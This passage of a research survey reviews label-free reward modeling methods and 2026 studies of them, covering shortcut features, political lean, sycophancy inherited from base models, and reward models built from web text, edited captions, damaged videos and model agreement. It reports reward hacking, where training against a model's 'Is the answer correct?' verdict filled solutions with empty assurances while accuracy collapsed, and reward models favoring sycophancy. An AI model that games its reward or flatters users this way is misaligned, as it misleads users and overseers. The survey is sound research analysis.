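A more likely problem is that the base model has learned the wanted concept but responds more strongly to something else in the text. Canavan and colleagues tested this with label-free methods, none of which involved fine-tuning. They used bootstrapped prompting in place of the slower ICM, along with several probes on the model's activations, including contrast-consistent search.

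Their math test used GSM8K problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. Llama 3.1 8B had to label the claim that the first solution was more correct than the second. Canavan and colleagues then changed the pairs in three ways:

- They added the line "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by the final answer of one of the two solutions. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy.
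- They gave one solution extra exclamation marks, question marks and periods. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy.
- They put one solution into the past or future tense. Most methods stayed within 2 points.

The researchers chose at random which solution the professor endorsed, so the professor was right only half the time. A method that was originally right on 75% of pairs would drop 10 points if it followed the professor blindly on 40% of them. Following the professor is reasonable for a model that can't do the sum, since professors in ordinary text are usually right about sums. The methods also gave the model no room to work through the problem. The test is good evidence that a method can follow an endorsement instead of correctness when correctness is hard to judge in one step. It is weaker evidence about problems that the model can solve easily.

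The punctuation result is more encouraging. Always preferring the solution with more exclamation marks would be perfectly consistent and easy to predict, yet most methods did not learn this rule. Canavan and colleagues suggest that professors' opinions are more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

A second experiment used political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement had one label for factual correctness and another for political stance, and the two were uncorrelated. When the prompt contained the claim that a statement was left-wing, the labels the methods produced followed stance, as they should. When the claim was that the statement was factually correct, the labels still matched stance better than correctness for every method except certain ensembles, which combine many probes.

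Llama 3.1 8B may not know whether many of these statements are true, but their political leaning is usually visible in the wording. The experiment cannot show whether the model ignores the facts or lacks them. In both cases, someone who asked for factual labels would get political ones and could not tell this from the labels.

The third experiment used reader comments from a news site. When Canavan and colleagues asked which comments were sexually explicit, the labels from every method except bootstrapped prompting matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. Bootstrapped prompting is the method closest to ICM, so ICM might have passed this test too. But bootstrapped prompting failed on the political statements, as did the other methods.

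The competing features in these experiments only resemble approval. A professor's endorsement is one person's view, and a response's political stance predicts the approval of readers who share it. No raters voted on the examples, so the results do not show how often a label-free method would choose the response that raters prefer when another response is better.

### Political values scored like arithmetic

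Many requests have no correct answer, and a label-free method should be unsure about them. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with liberal and conservative statements about policy. GPT-4o mini wrote a question for each statement to answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms, and made sure the statements contained only claims that nobody could mark right or wrong. An ideal method would give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect solutions very low scores, and political statements scores in between.

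They measured this with a quantity called relative confidence:

$$\frac{\tfrac12 V_M}{\tfrac12 V_M + \tfrac12 V_P + \tfrac14(\mu_M-\mu_P)^2}$$

$V_M$ and $V_P$ are the variances of the scores on math and political claims, and $\mu_M$ and $\mu_P$ are the averages. The result is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and it approaches 100% if political claims all get the same middling score.

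With Llama 3.1 70B, every method that used no labels for these tasks had a relative confidence below 60%. If the averages are equal, the political scores were spread more than 80% as widely as the math scores. Some of these methods had a better than 80% chance of scoring a random correct math solution above a random incorrect one. A probe trained on real labels, with 0.5 as its target for political claims, had a much higher relative confidence, so the model's activations contain the information needed to tell the two kinds of claim apart.

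The methods failed in different ways. According to *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a blog post on the same experiments, some probes learned to separate math from politics instead of correct answers from incorrect ones, and bootstrapped prompting marked all the liberal answers correct.

Marking all the liberal answers correct is a coherent labeling, but it doesn't track output quality or typical human approval. The claims were chosen to have no right answer, and American raters drawn evenly from both parties would split on most of them. The labels probably reflect the balance of opinion in the pretraining text, or how that text tends to phrase confident answers to such questions.

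Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the test was artificial, because few real datasets mix school math with gun policy. But the data for a general assistant does mix factual questions with questions of value. If raters split 55 to 45 on a pair of political answers, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(55/45), or about 0.2. If every label favors the liberal answer, the gap keeps growing as long as training continues.

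### Minority and individual tastes

Losing minority preferences matters outside politics too. Suppose 30% of users prefer a terse reply to a chatty one. Individual votes would give the chatty reply a score advantage of ln(70/30), or about 0.85, which a developer could notice. ICM gives each pair only the label that the model considers more probable, so its labels would not show the minority's preference. A majority vote among raters would also hide it, but the individual votes would still exist.

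ICM can predict a minority's taste if the prompt names the group and the pretraining text contains enough about it. Mahbub and colleagues, whose predictions worked well for Democrats and Republicans, warn that regions with a limited presence on the internet may be poorly represented. Of the 13 countries they studied, accuracy was lowest for Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain. Britain's low accuracy suggests that the amount of text is not the only cause. With four targeted survey answers, as for Nigeria, accuracy rose to 76% for Britain and 61% for Indonesia, compared with 61% and 54% with four randomly chosen answers.

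They also had chat models answer political questions on behalf of different groups. The models already represented Democrats well without examples, but ICM's examples made a significant difference for Republicans and Independents. This fits the liberal lean in Canavan and colleagues' results, although chat models have been trained on human feedback, which could have caused the lean.

Alizadeh and colleagues found similarly uneven results when they tested statements about human rights. ICM cut errors by more than 60% for categories such as race, appearance and socioeconomic status. The gains were smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity. The pretraining text presumably contains more open disagreement on these subjects, and coherence does not determine which side of a disagreement the labels should favor.

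Individual preferences are even harder to learn. Pretraining text may contain a lot about what Republicans think, but nothing about what a particular user likes in a poem. Someone with an unusual taste has to describe it or supply examples. The method then depends on some human judgment, though writing a few sentences may take far less work than producing thousands of labels.

### Steering the labels with a written description

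Wen and colleagues propose combining ICM with constitutional AI, in which people write principles for an assistant and an AI applies them when giving feedback. ICM would label which of two responses follows each principle more closely, and the labels would be used to train a reward model. They say people would still have to check whether the model interprets the principles as intended.

Descriptions do have some effect. Naming a country or a party changes ICM's labels in the intended direction, and a single word can do the same. Alizadeh and colleagues found far fewer errors on statements such as "women should have the right to equal pay" than on "women have the right to equal pay". They interpret this as a sign that the models have learned human aspirations against bias. But the version without "should" can also be read as a factual claim, which is false in many places, so some of the apparent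 bias may come from the models taking the statement literally.

Canavan and colleagues' prompts named the wanted feature plainly, but most methods followed a more salient one. In the political experiment, the labels followed stance under both prompts, so changing the description had little effect. The description worked better for bootstrapped prompting on the news comments, probably because Llama can tell from the text alone whether a comment is sexually explicit but often needs outside knowledge to tell whether a politician's claim is true. If so, a description can direct a model to one of several things it already judges well, but it can't give the model an ability to judge that it lacks.

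Longer descriptions do not guarantee the intended result either. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) used the published constitution for Anthropic's Claude models, a long document that explicitly discourages sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Three open models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) ranked responses according to the constitution. The researchers also broke the constitution into 329 specific criteria, had each model score the responses on the 89 most relevant, and worked out how much weight each criterion carried in the model's rankings.

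Sycophancy should have had a negative weight. Its weight was negative for GPT-OSS, near zero for Qwen, and positive for Gemma, so Gemma's rankings favored sycophantic responses, against the document's instructions. These models had been further trained as assistants and were not base models, and their rankings came from direct requests instead of a search for coherent labels. Still, the experiment is close to what Wen and colleagues propose, and it shows that a model can misapply a clearly written principle.

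The researchers could correct the problem because they had separate weights. When they penalized sycophancy, the trained models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. The effect carried over to a type of text not in the training data, though some sensitivity remained. By changing the weights on liberal and conservative arguments, they could also shift a model's political lean across a range about as wide as that between existing commercial and open models. A person has to choose these weights, which brings back human judgment, but others can read the weights and dispute them.

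Limiting a reward model to written criteria can also filter out errors in its training labels. Gaebler and colleagues flipped labels in a job-recommendation task to favor gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models passed this bias on to the models they trained, but reward models limited to the criteria passed on very little. The criteria measured unequal treatment without recording whom it favored. Labels from a coherence search could contain similar systematic errors.

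A list of criteria can introduce its own bias, however. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes training with written criteria, where 90.2% of the weight went to criteria for things a response should contain. Longer responses met more of these criteria, so training made responses longer even though no criterion mentioned length.

### Whether base models share raters' biases

If descriptions only partly determine the labels, the rest depends on what the base model associates with "better". A label-free method would avoid raters' biases toward length, flattery and agreement only if the base model did not already have them.

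There is fairly good evidence that base models are biased toward agreeing with the user. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families, from the base model to the released assistant. They put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and measured how far the odds of B rose. Every base model shifted toward the claimed answer. Base models also shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger who is usually wrong, and their ranking of such sources matched that of the released assistants in 196 of 200 comparisons.

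Much of the effect in base models came from the mention of an answer rather than from trust in whoever endorsed it. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement. The professor's authority, or the user's own opinion, added about one unit of log-odds, which multiplies the odds of the named answer by about 2.7. In three of the five model families, further training increased this amount to between two and four units.

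Other studies also find that the tendency predates training on human preferences. In *Not Just RLHF* (2026), base models gave in to wrong answers at least as often as their assistant versions in 10 of 12 comparisons. In one comparison, a Qwen base model gave in 92.0% of the time and its assistant version 37.9%. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined Llama 3.1 8B's attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. The ten heads most responsible for the behavior had almost the same average effect in the base model as in the assistant (0.118 and 0.117).

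Studies disagree about whether language models give in to a user's objection before they have had any assistant training. Yao and colleagues found that base models mostly kept their answers when told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", while every assistant version abandoned more of theirs. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints (saved versions) from 30 lines of model development and found that in most lines the models already gave in before assistant training. Later training could strengthen or weaken the habit.

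The two experiments measured different things. Yao and colleagues used questions that the model had answered correctly on its own. Huang and Cai used moral cases, such as a person who deliberately bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, and wrote the model's first answer for it. Models may more easily abandon an answer they would not have produced themselves.

Huang and Cai also found a clue to the habit's origin. In OLMo-3 7B, it rose sharply late in pretraining, when the developers introduced data containing instructions. Before then, an opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict by 24 percentage points more than a neutral remark did. Within 2,000 training steps, the difference was 59 points. The developers still call the result a base model, so a method called label-free because it starts from one can depend on a good deal of material written to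 show how an assistant should respond.

These studies measured what a model answers, whereas a reward model has to compare two answers. Only the professor test comes close to that task. But an ICM prompt for a preference pair contains the user's message, including any opinion in it, so the response that agrees with the user probably has an advantage. Training could enlarge even a small advantage. The theorems in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* show that sycophancy grows when agreeable responses are overrepresented among those the reward model scores highly, whether or not the reward model learned from people.

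There seems to be no published test of whether base models prefer the longer of two equally good answers. Existing tests use reward models trained on human preferences, and *One Bias After Another* found that some of these favor wordy solutions and others concise ones. Researchers could test base models for a length preference by padding one response in each pair with repetition and counting how often ICM labels the padded response better. The same method would work for compliments to the user, for which there is equally little direct evidence.

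Base models also have preferences that don't come from raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports how reward models scored every word in their vocabularies as a reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Llama ranked words about achievement and independence higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. One developer had used the same preference data to train a reward model from each base model. The Llama version gave its top scores to variants of "Freedom" and the Gemma version to variants of "Love".

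They found the same difference in the base models' word probabilities, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models on human preference data. A label-free method has no human data to counteract such leanings, so two developers using the same unlabeled pairs and prompt but different base models could get reward models that disagree about values. On these questions, neither reward model would be tracking the typical rater or measuring quality.

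### Ensembles and easy labeled data

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, ensembling, combines many probes in the hope that some respond to the wanted feature even if another feature is more salient. They used up to 256 probes, some with random directions and others from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most.

One way of combining the probes was to add them one by one, reversing any that disagreed with the ensemble so far on more than half the examples. This stops the probes from canceling each other out, but it also means that a feature that dominates most of them will dominate the ensemble.

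The second remedy uses labeled data from an easy task. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, hoping it would learn a general idea of truth. They also combined this training with the contrast-consistent search loss on the unlabeled target data. In a third variant, they used the easy task to set the weights in an ensemble of probes. A probe that ranked a true statement above a false one 90% of the time got about 55 times the weight of a probe that performed at chance.

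Both remedies helped only some of the time. Ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods that avoided the political shortcut on the PolitiFact statements, but they did not avoid the toxicity shortcut on the news comments. Every variant still had a relative confidence below 60% on the mixture of math and politics. Rescaling the probes to have equal influence made the results worse when the professor's opinion was present.

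The easy labels are an attractive compromise because they are cheap and nearly free of error, but they are labels about facts. A probe that has learned which numbers are larger may help detect a wrong sum in a chatbot's answer, though it would not obviously help judge whether a letter to a landlord is too aggressive.

The most useful easy preference pairs would include an attractive answer that is plainly wrong, like the friendly explanation that an $80 coat still costs $80. A program could generate thousands of such pairs and check the arithmetic without a rater. It is an open question whether a reward model trained on them would also prefer the correct answer in a long proof. Training on the number statements did not carry over reliably even to much simpler material.

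## Reward models built without any judgments: web text, edited captions and agreement between models

A programmer who plants a mistake in a correct answer can label the pair without asking anyone which version is better. In 2026, several research groups built whole reward models on this idea. ICM has a base model choose between two responses, but these methods ask neither a person nor a model to choose. Either the way a pair is made determines the winner, or a formula replaces the comparison, for instance by measuring how likely another model would be to write the same response. The reward model then learns whatever the pairs or the formula distinguish, which may be close to output quality or to predicted approval, or may have little to do with either.

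### Real continuations against misplaced ones

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, cut web text about mathematics into stretches of 1,536 tokens. The first 512 tokens of each serve as the prompt and the other 1,024 as the preferred response. The rejected responses are the endings of the other stretches in the same training batch.

One page in the data asks for the height of a room whose floor measures 24 by 48 feet and whose space diagonal is 56 feet. If the page were split right after the question, the preferred response would open with the correct answer, 16 feet, followed by an invitation to report mistakes and a list of similar problems. A rejected response might come from the middle of a page about compound interest.

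For a batch of $B$ stretches with prompts $p_i$ and continuations $r_i$, the reward model $s$ minimizes

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{j\neq i}-\log\sigma\big(s(p_i,r_i)-s(p_i,r_j)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is the Bradley-Terry penalty, with the real continuation in place of the response that a rater chose. A batch of 32 stretches yields 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons. A second, smaller term discourages scores far from zero, because noisy comparisons can otherwise push a few responses to extreme values.

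With the base model Llama 3.2 3B and 11 million tokens of text, this training raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 points overall, 16.1 on math and 5.4 on safety. These gains compare the best point of the training run with the same model using an untrained scoring layer. Untrained scoring layers averaged about 26%, which is close to chance, since most of the benchmark asks for the one good response out of four. The trained Llama model reached 36.2%, so it had learned something but still judged responses poorly. A version built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant, reached 57.0%.

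The safety gain probably comes from something general, such as a better ability to recognize whether a response belongs with its prompt, because web pages about mathematics contain almost nothing on which requests an assistant should refuse. An ablation also suggests this. When Fan and colleagues split the text only at the ends of sentences, the overall gain shrank from 7.7 points to 0.8. They explain that splitting anywhere keeps neighboring stretches of one page in the same batch, so the model has to tell the right continuation from others on the same subject. Splitting mid-sentence may also help because only the real continuation completes the broken sentence.

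If the page had given the room's height as 18 feet, the training would have favored 18 feet just as strongly. The model learns what tends to come next in real text. This is neither quality nor approval, but it partly reflects both, because pages about mathematics mostly contain correct answers and people usually publish what they expect readers to accept.

### What the best possible score measures

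Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, worked out where this kind of training leads. Let $P(a)$ be the probability that response $a$ turns up as a preferred response, and $Q(a)$ the probability that it turns up as a rejected one. If the two sides of a comparison are drawn independently, $a$ beats $b$ in the data with weight $P(a)Q(b)$, and $b$ beats $a$ with weight $P(b)Q(a)$. The score gap with the lowest penalty is the logarithm of the ratio between these weights:

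$$\beta\,[s(a)-s(b)] = \log\frac{P(a)\,Q(b)}{P(b)\,Q(a)} = \log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}-\log\frac{P(b)}{Q(b)}$$

where $\beta$ is a fixed scaling constant. One rule satisfies this equation for every pair at once: a response's score is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P}{Q}$, plus a constant. This is the density-ratio result. The ideal reward model measures how much more typical a response is of the preferred side than of the rejected side, so whoever designs the rejected responses also designs the reward.

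The proof assumes that the reward model can represent any function and that every response possible on one side is possible on the other. Li and colleagues' data and very simple reward model meet neither condition, and an eighth of the weight in their training goes to pairs that are not independent. The result therefore shows roughly what the training favors but doesn't predict exact scores.

In the web-text method, the rejected responses are ordinary passages from elsewhere, so the ratio compares how common a passage is after the prompt with how common it is in general. Li and colleagues use a simplified model to show how such a ratio can fail to measure quality. Suppose that 90% of passages on every subject are correct, and that passages about box dimensions make up 1% of all text but 50% of what follows a question about boxes. A correct passage about boxes then has a ratio of 0.45 to 0.009,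 and a wrong one 0.05 to 0.001. Both ratios are 50, so the two passages get the same score, which reflects only their subject.

The simplified model underestimates how well the ratio works on questions with a definite answer, because it treats correctness as equally common everywhere. "16 feet" follows the question about the room much more often than it appears in other places, and "18 feet" probably does not. The ratio is therefore higher for the answer that real text usually gives to a question. For school mathematics, that answer is nearly always right, which may be why math improved the most. Where most pages repeat a popular myth, the ratio would be higher for the myth.

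### Captions with one wrong detail

Li and colleagues avoid the problem of shared subjects by making most rejected responses out of the preferred ones. Each preferred response is a caption that a person wrote for a photograph. A program changes a detail to make the rejected one, so that two brown horses beside a red fence become two brown horses beside a blue fence. Other edits reorder the sentences or attach the end of another caption, and a few pairs use the caption of a different photograph as the rejected response.

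The reward model consists of Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images and text, and a "head" that computes a score as a weighted sum of the activations in one of Qwen3-VL's layers. Training changes only the head, which has just 2,048 weights in the smallest version.

Swapping a color in a caption leaves its author, style and length unchanged, so the density ratio measures little except the false detail. Li and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, training a head to prefer human captions over model-written captions of the same photographs. That head scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, where chance is 50%, and when choosing among a model's captions, it picked ones with more invented objects than a random choice would have. It had learned to recognize human authors, as the density-ratio result predicts.

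When trained on edited captions, the largest version agreed with the gold labels of VL-RewardBench on 72.4% of pairs, against 65.8% for GPT-4o, and it was about level with GPT-4o on two other benchmarks. On one of these two, Li and colleagues also asked the underlying 32-billion-parameter model directly which response was better, and its answers were 4.7 points more accurate than the head's. The head therefore captures only part of the model's ability to judge responses, though it takes much less compute to run.

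Two heads with nearly the same benchmark score can still reward different things. Li and colleagues ranked the edited captions by how much each edit lowered the score from CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. They trained one head on the quarter of pairs with the largest drops and another on the quarter with the smallest. On Multimodal RewardBench, the first head scored 59.7% and the second 60.3%. On the VL-RewardBench pairs that test for hallucination, meaning details that are not in the image, the first scored 72.0% and the second 78.4%. The first did better on reasoning, with 63.4% against 56.8%.

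The hallucination gap of 6.4 points is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The reasoning gap is less certain because it rests on only 317 pairs. The heads trained on the two sets may also differ partly in whether they learned from early or late mistakes, because CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a caption and the edit comes later than that in 43% of all pairs.

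Planted errors are also a poor substitute for a model's own errors. The heads ranked a caption above a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time, but when used to pick the most truthful of 16 captions from the same model, they did no better than the model's default caption. Li and colleagues therefore retrained the head on the model's own successes and failures, which they separated automatically. They checked answers to questions against answer keys and captions with CHAIR, a measure that flags objects a caption mentions but the photograph does not contain.

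Choosing captions with the retrained head cut the share that mentioned an invented object by 5.1 points compared with the default captions, and by 4.1 points on photographs left out of the training. Its accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 61.5%, compared with 67.9% for the head it replaced. According to the abstract, the retrained head scored lower on every reward benchmark, but in the detailed results it scored slightly higher on the reasoning part of MMRB2 (53.9% against 53.3%). With a larger version of Qwen3-VL, a head trained starting from the old one rather than from scratch also scored slightly higher on VL-RewardBench (69.0% against 68.0%).

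A mismatch between the retraining data and the benchmark could explain these results as well as the idea that quality rose while agreement with raters fell. About 70% of the retraining pairs came from questions with answer keys, while VL-RewardBench mostly tests other skills, on mistakes made by other models. The CHAIR metric was also used both to label the captions and to measure the improvement, so the experiment shows that captions mentioned fewer absent objects, but not whether they became more accurate or informative in other ways.

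### Videos with one thing broken

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *IsoVRBench*, applied the same principle to reward models for AI-generated video. They take a generated clip, damage or replace it using one of eight methods, and always count the original as better. Some methods make a specific change, such as cutting the clip into six segments and shuffling them, or holding frames so that the motion stutters. Three replace the clip with one from a weaker video generator.

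They trained a reward model on 160,000 such pairs and compared it with VideoReward, a model with the same architecture trained on a larger set of human preferences. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a predictor whose only input is which two generators made the clips, and which picks the generator that usually wins.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Trained on damaged clips | Trained on human preferences | Generator names only |
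|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBench-2.0 | 11,029 | 60.1% | 56.3% | 78.2% |
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 20,997 | 71.5% | 73.2% | 77.4% |
| GenAI-Bench | 1,270 | 67.9% | 69.9% | 74.1% |
| MJ-Bench-Video | 116 | 61.2% | 66.4% | – |

All four benchmarks use gold labels from people, so the 3.8-point lead on VBench-2.0 means the label-free model agreed with human judgments more often. The benchmark can't show that the model judged quality better than raters do. The deficit on MJ-Bench-Video amounts to six pairs.

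The last column also shows how much of these scores a model could get by recognizing generators. The predictor that saw only generator names beat VideoReward on the same pairs in all three benchmarks where Li and colleagues tested the predictor. (The VBench-2.0 figure is from a subset of 2,494 pairs, on which VideoReward scored 50.6%.) Knowing the generator helps because some generators do make better videos, but it makes predictions worse when a new generator appears.

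VideoReward seems to have this handicap on VBench-2.0, which includes videos from four generators. It rated Kling and CogVideo, which also appear in its training data, higher than people did. It rated Sora and HunyuanVideo, which do not, lower than people did. People preferred Sora in 61.9% of its comparisons, while VideoReward preferred it in 47.9%. With only four generators, Li and colleagues estimate that such a pattern would arise by chance one time in eight. If the pattern is real, the label-free model outperformed VideoReward on VBench-2.0 partly because VideoReward's shortcut stopped working there. In five of the eight kinds of damage used to train the label-free model, both videos in a pair come from the same generator, so the model had less opportunity to learn the shortcut. That may also have lowered its scores on benchmarks where the shortcut helps.

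The shuffled clips show most clearly what a reward model trained on human preferences can miss. Human viewers picked the intact clip in all 45 pairs they judged, while VideoReward picked it in 60.8% of 1,000 pairs. The model trained on damaged clips reached 84.9% on new prompts, though its training included the same kind of damage. Raters would notice a shuffled video at once, so shuffling lowers both quality and approval. VideoReward presumably often missed it because the videos in its training data differed in many ways, and raters rarely chose between them based on frame order.

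The damaged clips provide almost no evidence about the disagreement set, because Li and colleagues require that people notice each kind of damage and prefer the intact clip. They checked this with raters, who agreed with the intended label on 347 of 360 pairs. A flaw that viewers overlook, such as a shadow that falls in a physically impossible direction, would not meet the requirement.

### How likely another model finds the response

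Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, do without pairs altogether. They use a second language model, the verifier, and reward a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ by the average log probability that the verifier gives to its $T$ tokens:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\phi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

The verifier $\pi_\phi$ is not trained for the task and never answers a question about the response. In the main experiments it was a small assistant from Google's Gemma family, and the reward applied to each token separately. The models trained with this reward had between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, preferred them to the same models before this training in 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons.

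The mathematics of this reward is that of imitation. Averaged over the responses of the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, it equals

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_\phi)-H(\pi_\theta)$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how varied the responses are. The reward rises as the model comes to resemble the verifier and as its responses become less varied. Without a counterweight, the best policy would be to give the verifier's single most probable response every time.

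Imitating a model that knows more can improve quality. Gorbett and Shirazi give an example in which their trained model correctly translates "good evening" into French as "bonsoir", while a model of the same family trained on preference data offers "bonjour". But they acknowledge that the reward measures how unsurprising a response is, which is different from whether it is correct.

The coat question shows how this kind of reward can favor a wrong answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the verifier gives a log probability of about −0.4 to each of 57 tokens in the friendly explanation and −4 to each of the three tokens that carry the false claim. The explanation then averages −0.58. If the three tokens of the correct answer, "$75.", average −1.2 because the verifier has had no room to do the calculation, the wrong answer earns the higher reward. A fluent mistake generally occupies few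 tokens, so averaging over tokens dilutes its effect on the reward.

A likelihood also depends on wording that has no bearing on truth. In one of the caption experiments in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, a program altered captions in ways that kept them true. A judge based on likelihood still scored the original wording higher 91% of the time. The trained heads did not favor the original, and one of them usually scored the altered version higher.

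Some of the improvement does not come from the verifier's knowledge. When Gorbett and Shirazi replaced the verifier with a network of random weights, the trained model still beat its starting point in 55.8% of comparisons. Every real verifier did better, with win rates of up to 70.0%, and larger verifiers generally helped more. The best verifier's win rate was 20 points above an even split, and about 14 of those points can be attributed to the verifier itself.

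### Agreement among models that solve the problem separately

Different language models tend to make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) uses this to pick the best of 12 solutions by one model. Four models from different developers each solve the problem once, without seeing the solutions or each other's work. The method then picks the solution whose final answer most of the four also reached.

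On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the panel chose a correct solution 96.6% of the time, compared with 95.2% for a majority vote among the 12 solutions and 95.6% for the best of four reward models trained on labeled mathematics. The panel's lead over the majority vote was much larger on a harder competition, AIME 2024, where the panel scored 56.7% and the vote 36.7%, though AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. Asking a single model to score the 12 solutions was the weakest method there, at 30.0%.

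Liu also tried agreement as a training signal by fine-tuning models on solutions that the panel's consensus accepted. For models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, this gave most of the improvement that correct answers would have given.

The panel fails when all its members make the same mistake. Liu derives a formula for how often this happens:

$$s^M\prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j},\qquad k=\frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

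Here $M$ is the number of models, $a$ their average accuracy, $\rho$ the correlation between their errors, and $s$ the probability that an incorrect model gives the most common wrong answer. Four models that are each right 70% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.47 (Liu's average for models from different developers), would all be wrong on 11.4% of problems, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent. They would all give the most common wrong answer on 0.7% of problems if $s$ were 0.5, and on 7.5% if $s$ were 0.9.

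The four models agreed on a wrong answer for 0.4% of problems in MATH-500, 3.0% in GPQA (graduate-level science) and 14.3% in MMLU-Pro (a broad multiple-choice test). Liu examined the six GPQA cases and found that two were correct answers in an unexpected format. The other four came from shared habits, such as reporting an energy per mole when the answer key expected it per gram. These habits probably come from textbooks, so a typical reader might well accept the models' answer too.

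Because the panel solves each problem separately and looks only at final answers, persuasive phrases in a response do not affect its score. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) instead has a model read the solution, and the reward is the model's probability of answering "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy on school math rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching training with the true answers. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer had to be right. Averaging the verdicts of four models did not prevent the collapse, because the same phrases worked on most of them. Including the true answer in 1% of the evaluation prompts largely prevented it.

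A panel of this kind needs answers that a program can compare. Most requests to an assistant, such as for a poem or a letter to a landlord, don't have such answers, so consensus on them would have to be defined differently. Code is a partial exception, because two programs agree if they produce the same outputs. In Liu's test on a set of programming problems, programs from a unanimous panel passed hidden tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% when the panel was split.

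The models could vote on which of two responses is better, but that brings back the judgments that the method was meant to avoid. It also removes the reason agreement works, which is that mistaken models usually give different answers when a problem has many possible wrong ones. A comparison has only one wrong answer, so every mistaken model votes for the same response and $s$ is 1. In the example above, the rate of unanimous mistakes would rise to the full 11.4%. If several models share a bias toward long or agreeable responses, their agreement would largely reflect that bias.

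Alternatively, each model could write its own response, and the reward could measure how close the assistant's response comes to the others. This would favor the most typical response, much as Gorbett and Shirazi's reward does. A poem about a goldfish would score highest if it read like the poems four other assistants wrote. Using a panel of models to check specific claims seems more promising. If the letter to the landlord states a notice period, each model could work out the period separately to check it, but the letter's tone would need another judge.

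### Where human judgments come back in

Human judgments still influence all five methods through their starting models, the choices made during development and the tests used to measure success.

| Source of the reward | Human judgments behind the reward | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations of web text | Filtering of the pages for quality; in the Qwen versions, earlier training as an assistant | RewardBench, with the best point of the run picked by its labels |
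| Edited captions | Choice of layer on a labeled benchmark; Qwen3-VL's earlier training as an assistant | Benchmarks with human labels; answer keys; lists of the objects in each photograph |
| Damaged videos | Raters' check of each kind of damage; the starting model's earlier training as an assistant | Benchmarks with human labels |
| Another model's likelihood | The verifier's earlier training as an assistant | Two AI judges |
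| Agreement between models | The panel members' earlier training as assistants | Answer keys and program tests |

These routes differ greatly in how much information about human judgments they can carry. In the caption experiments, labels entered the training of the edited-caption heads only through the choice of layer. Picking one of 36 layers conveys at most about five bits, equivalent to five yes-or-no answers. The choice still mattered, because the chosen layer scored 5.8 points higher than the last one in one version of the model. It could also favor a layer whose activations happen to suit the raters of the benchmark used to choose it. The researchers properly treated that benchmark as a development set and relied on the other two as evidence of transfer.

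Human preferences can have a much broader influence through a model's earlier training as an assistant, which usually draws on them and shapes every activation that a head reads. The Llama results of Fan and colleagues show that the web-text method can work without such training. Their similarly sized Qwen version scored 46.2% on RewardBench 2, ten points higher than the Llama base model. However, the two models come from different developers, so assistant training is only one possible reason for the gap. A cleaner experiment would train the same head on the base and assistant versions of one model and compare them on a disagreement set.

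Human raters' preferences can reach the model most directly through the likelihood reward, which trains it to write what the verifier would write. If human ratings made the verifier agreeable, the reward will favor agreeable responses without any new human labels. Gorbett and Shirazi tested one base model as a verifier, using it to score its own further training. The further-trained model beat the original in 63.0% of comparisons, so some of the benefit doesn't depend on a verifier trained as an assistant. Training with the best assistant verifier reached 70.0%, but that verifier was also much larger.

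Their evaluation has the same weakness. The two AI judges agreed closely, but that is reassuring only if their errors are independent. Both are commercial assistants that learned from human feedback, and Liu's measurements suggest that even models from different developers share many mistakes. A model that has learned to write like a larger assistant could score well with such judges through style alone. Questions with answer keys, like the one about "good evening", would show how often the trained model's answers are also more accurate.

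## Training an assistant against a label-free reward model

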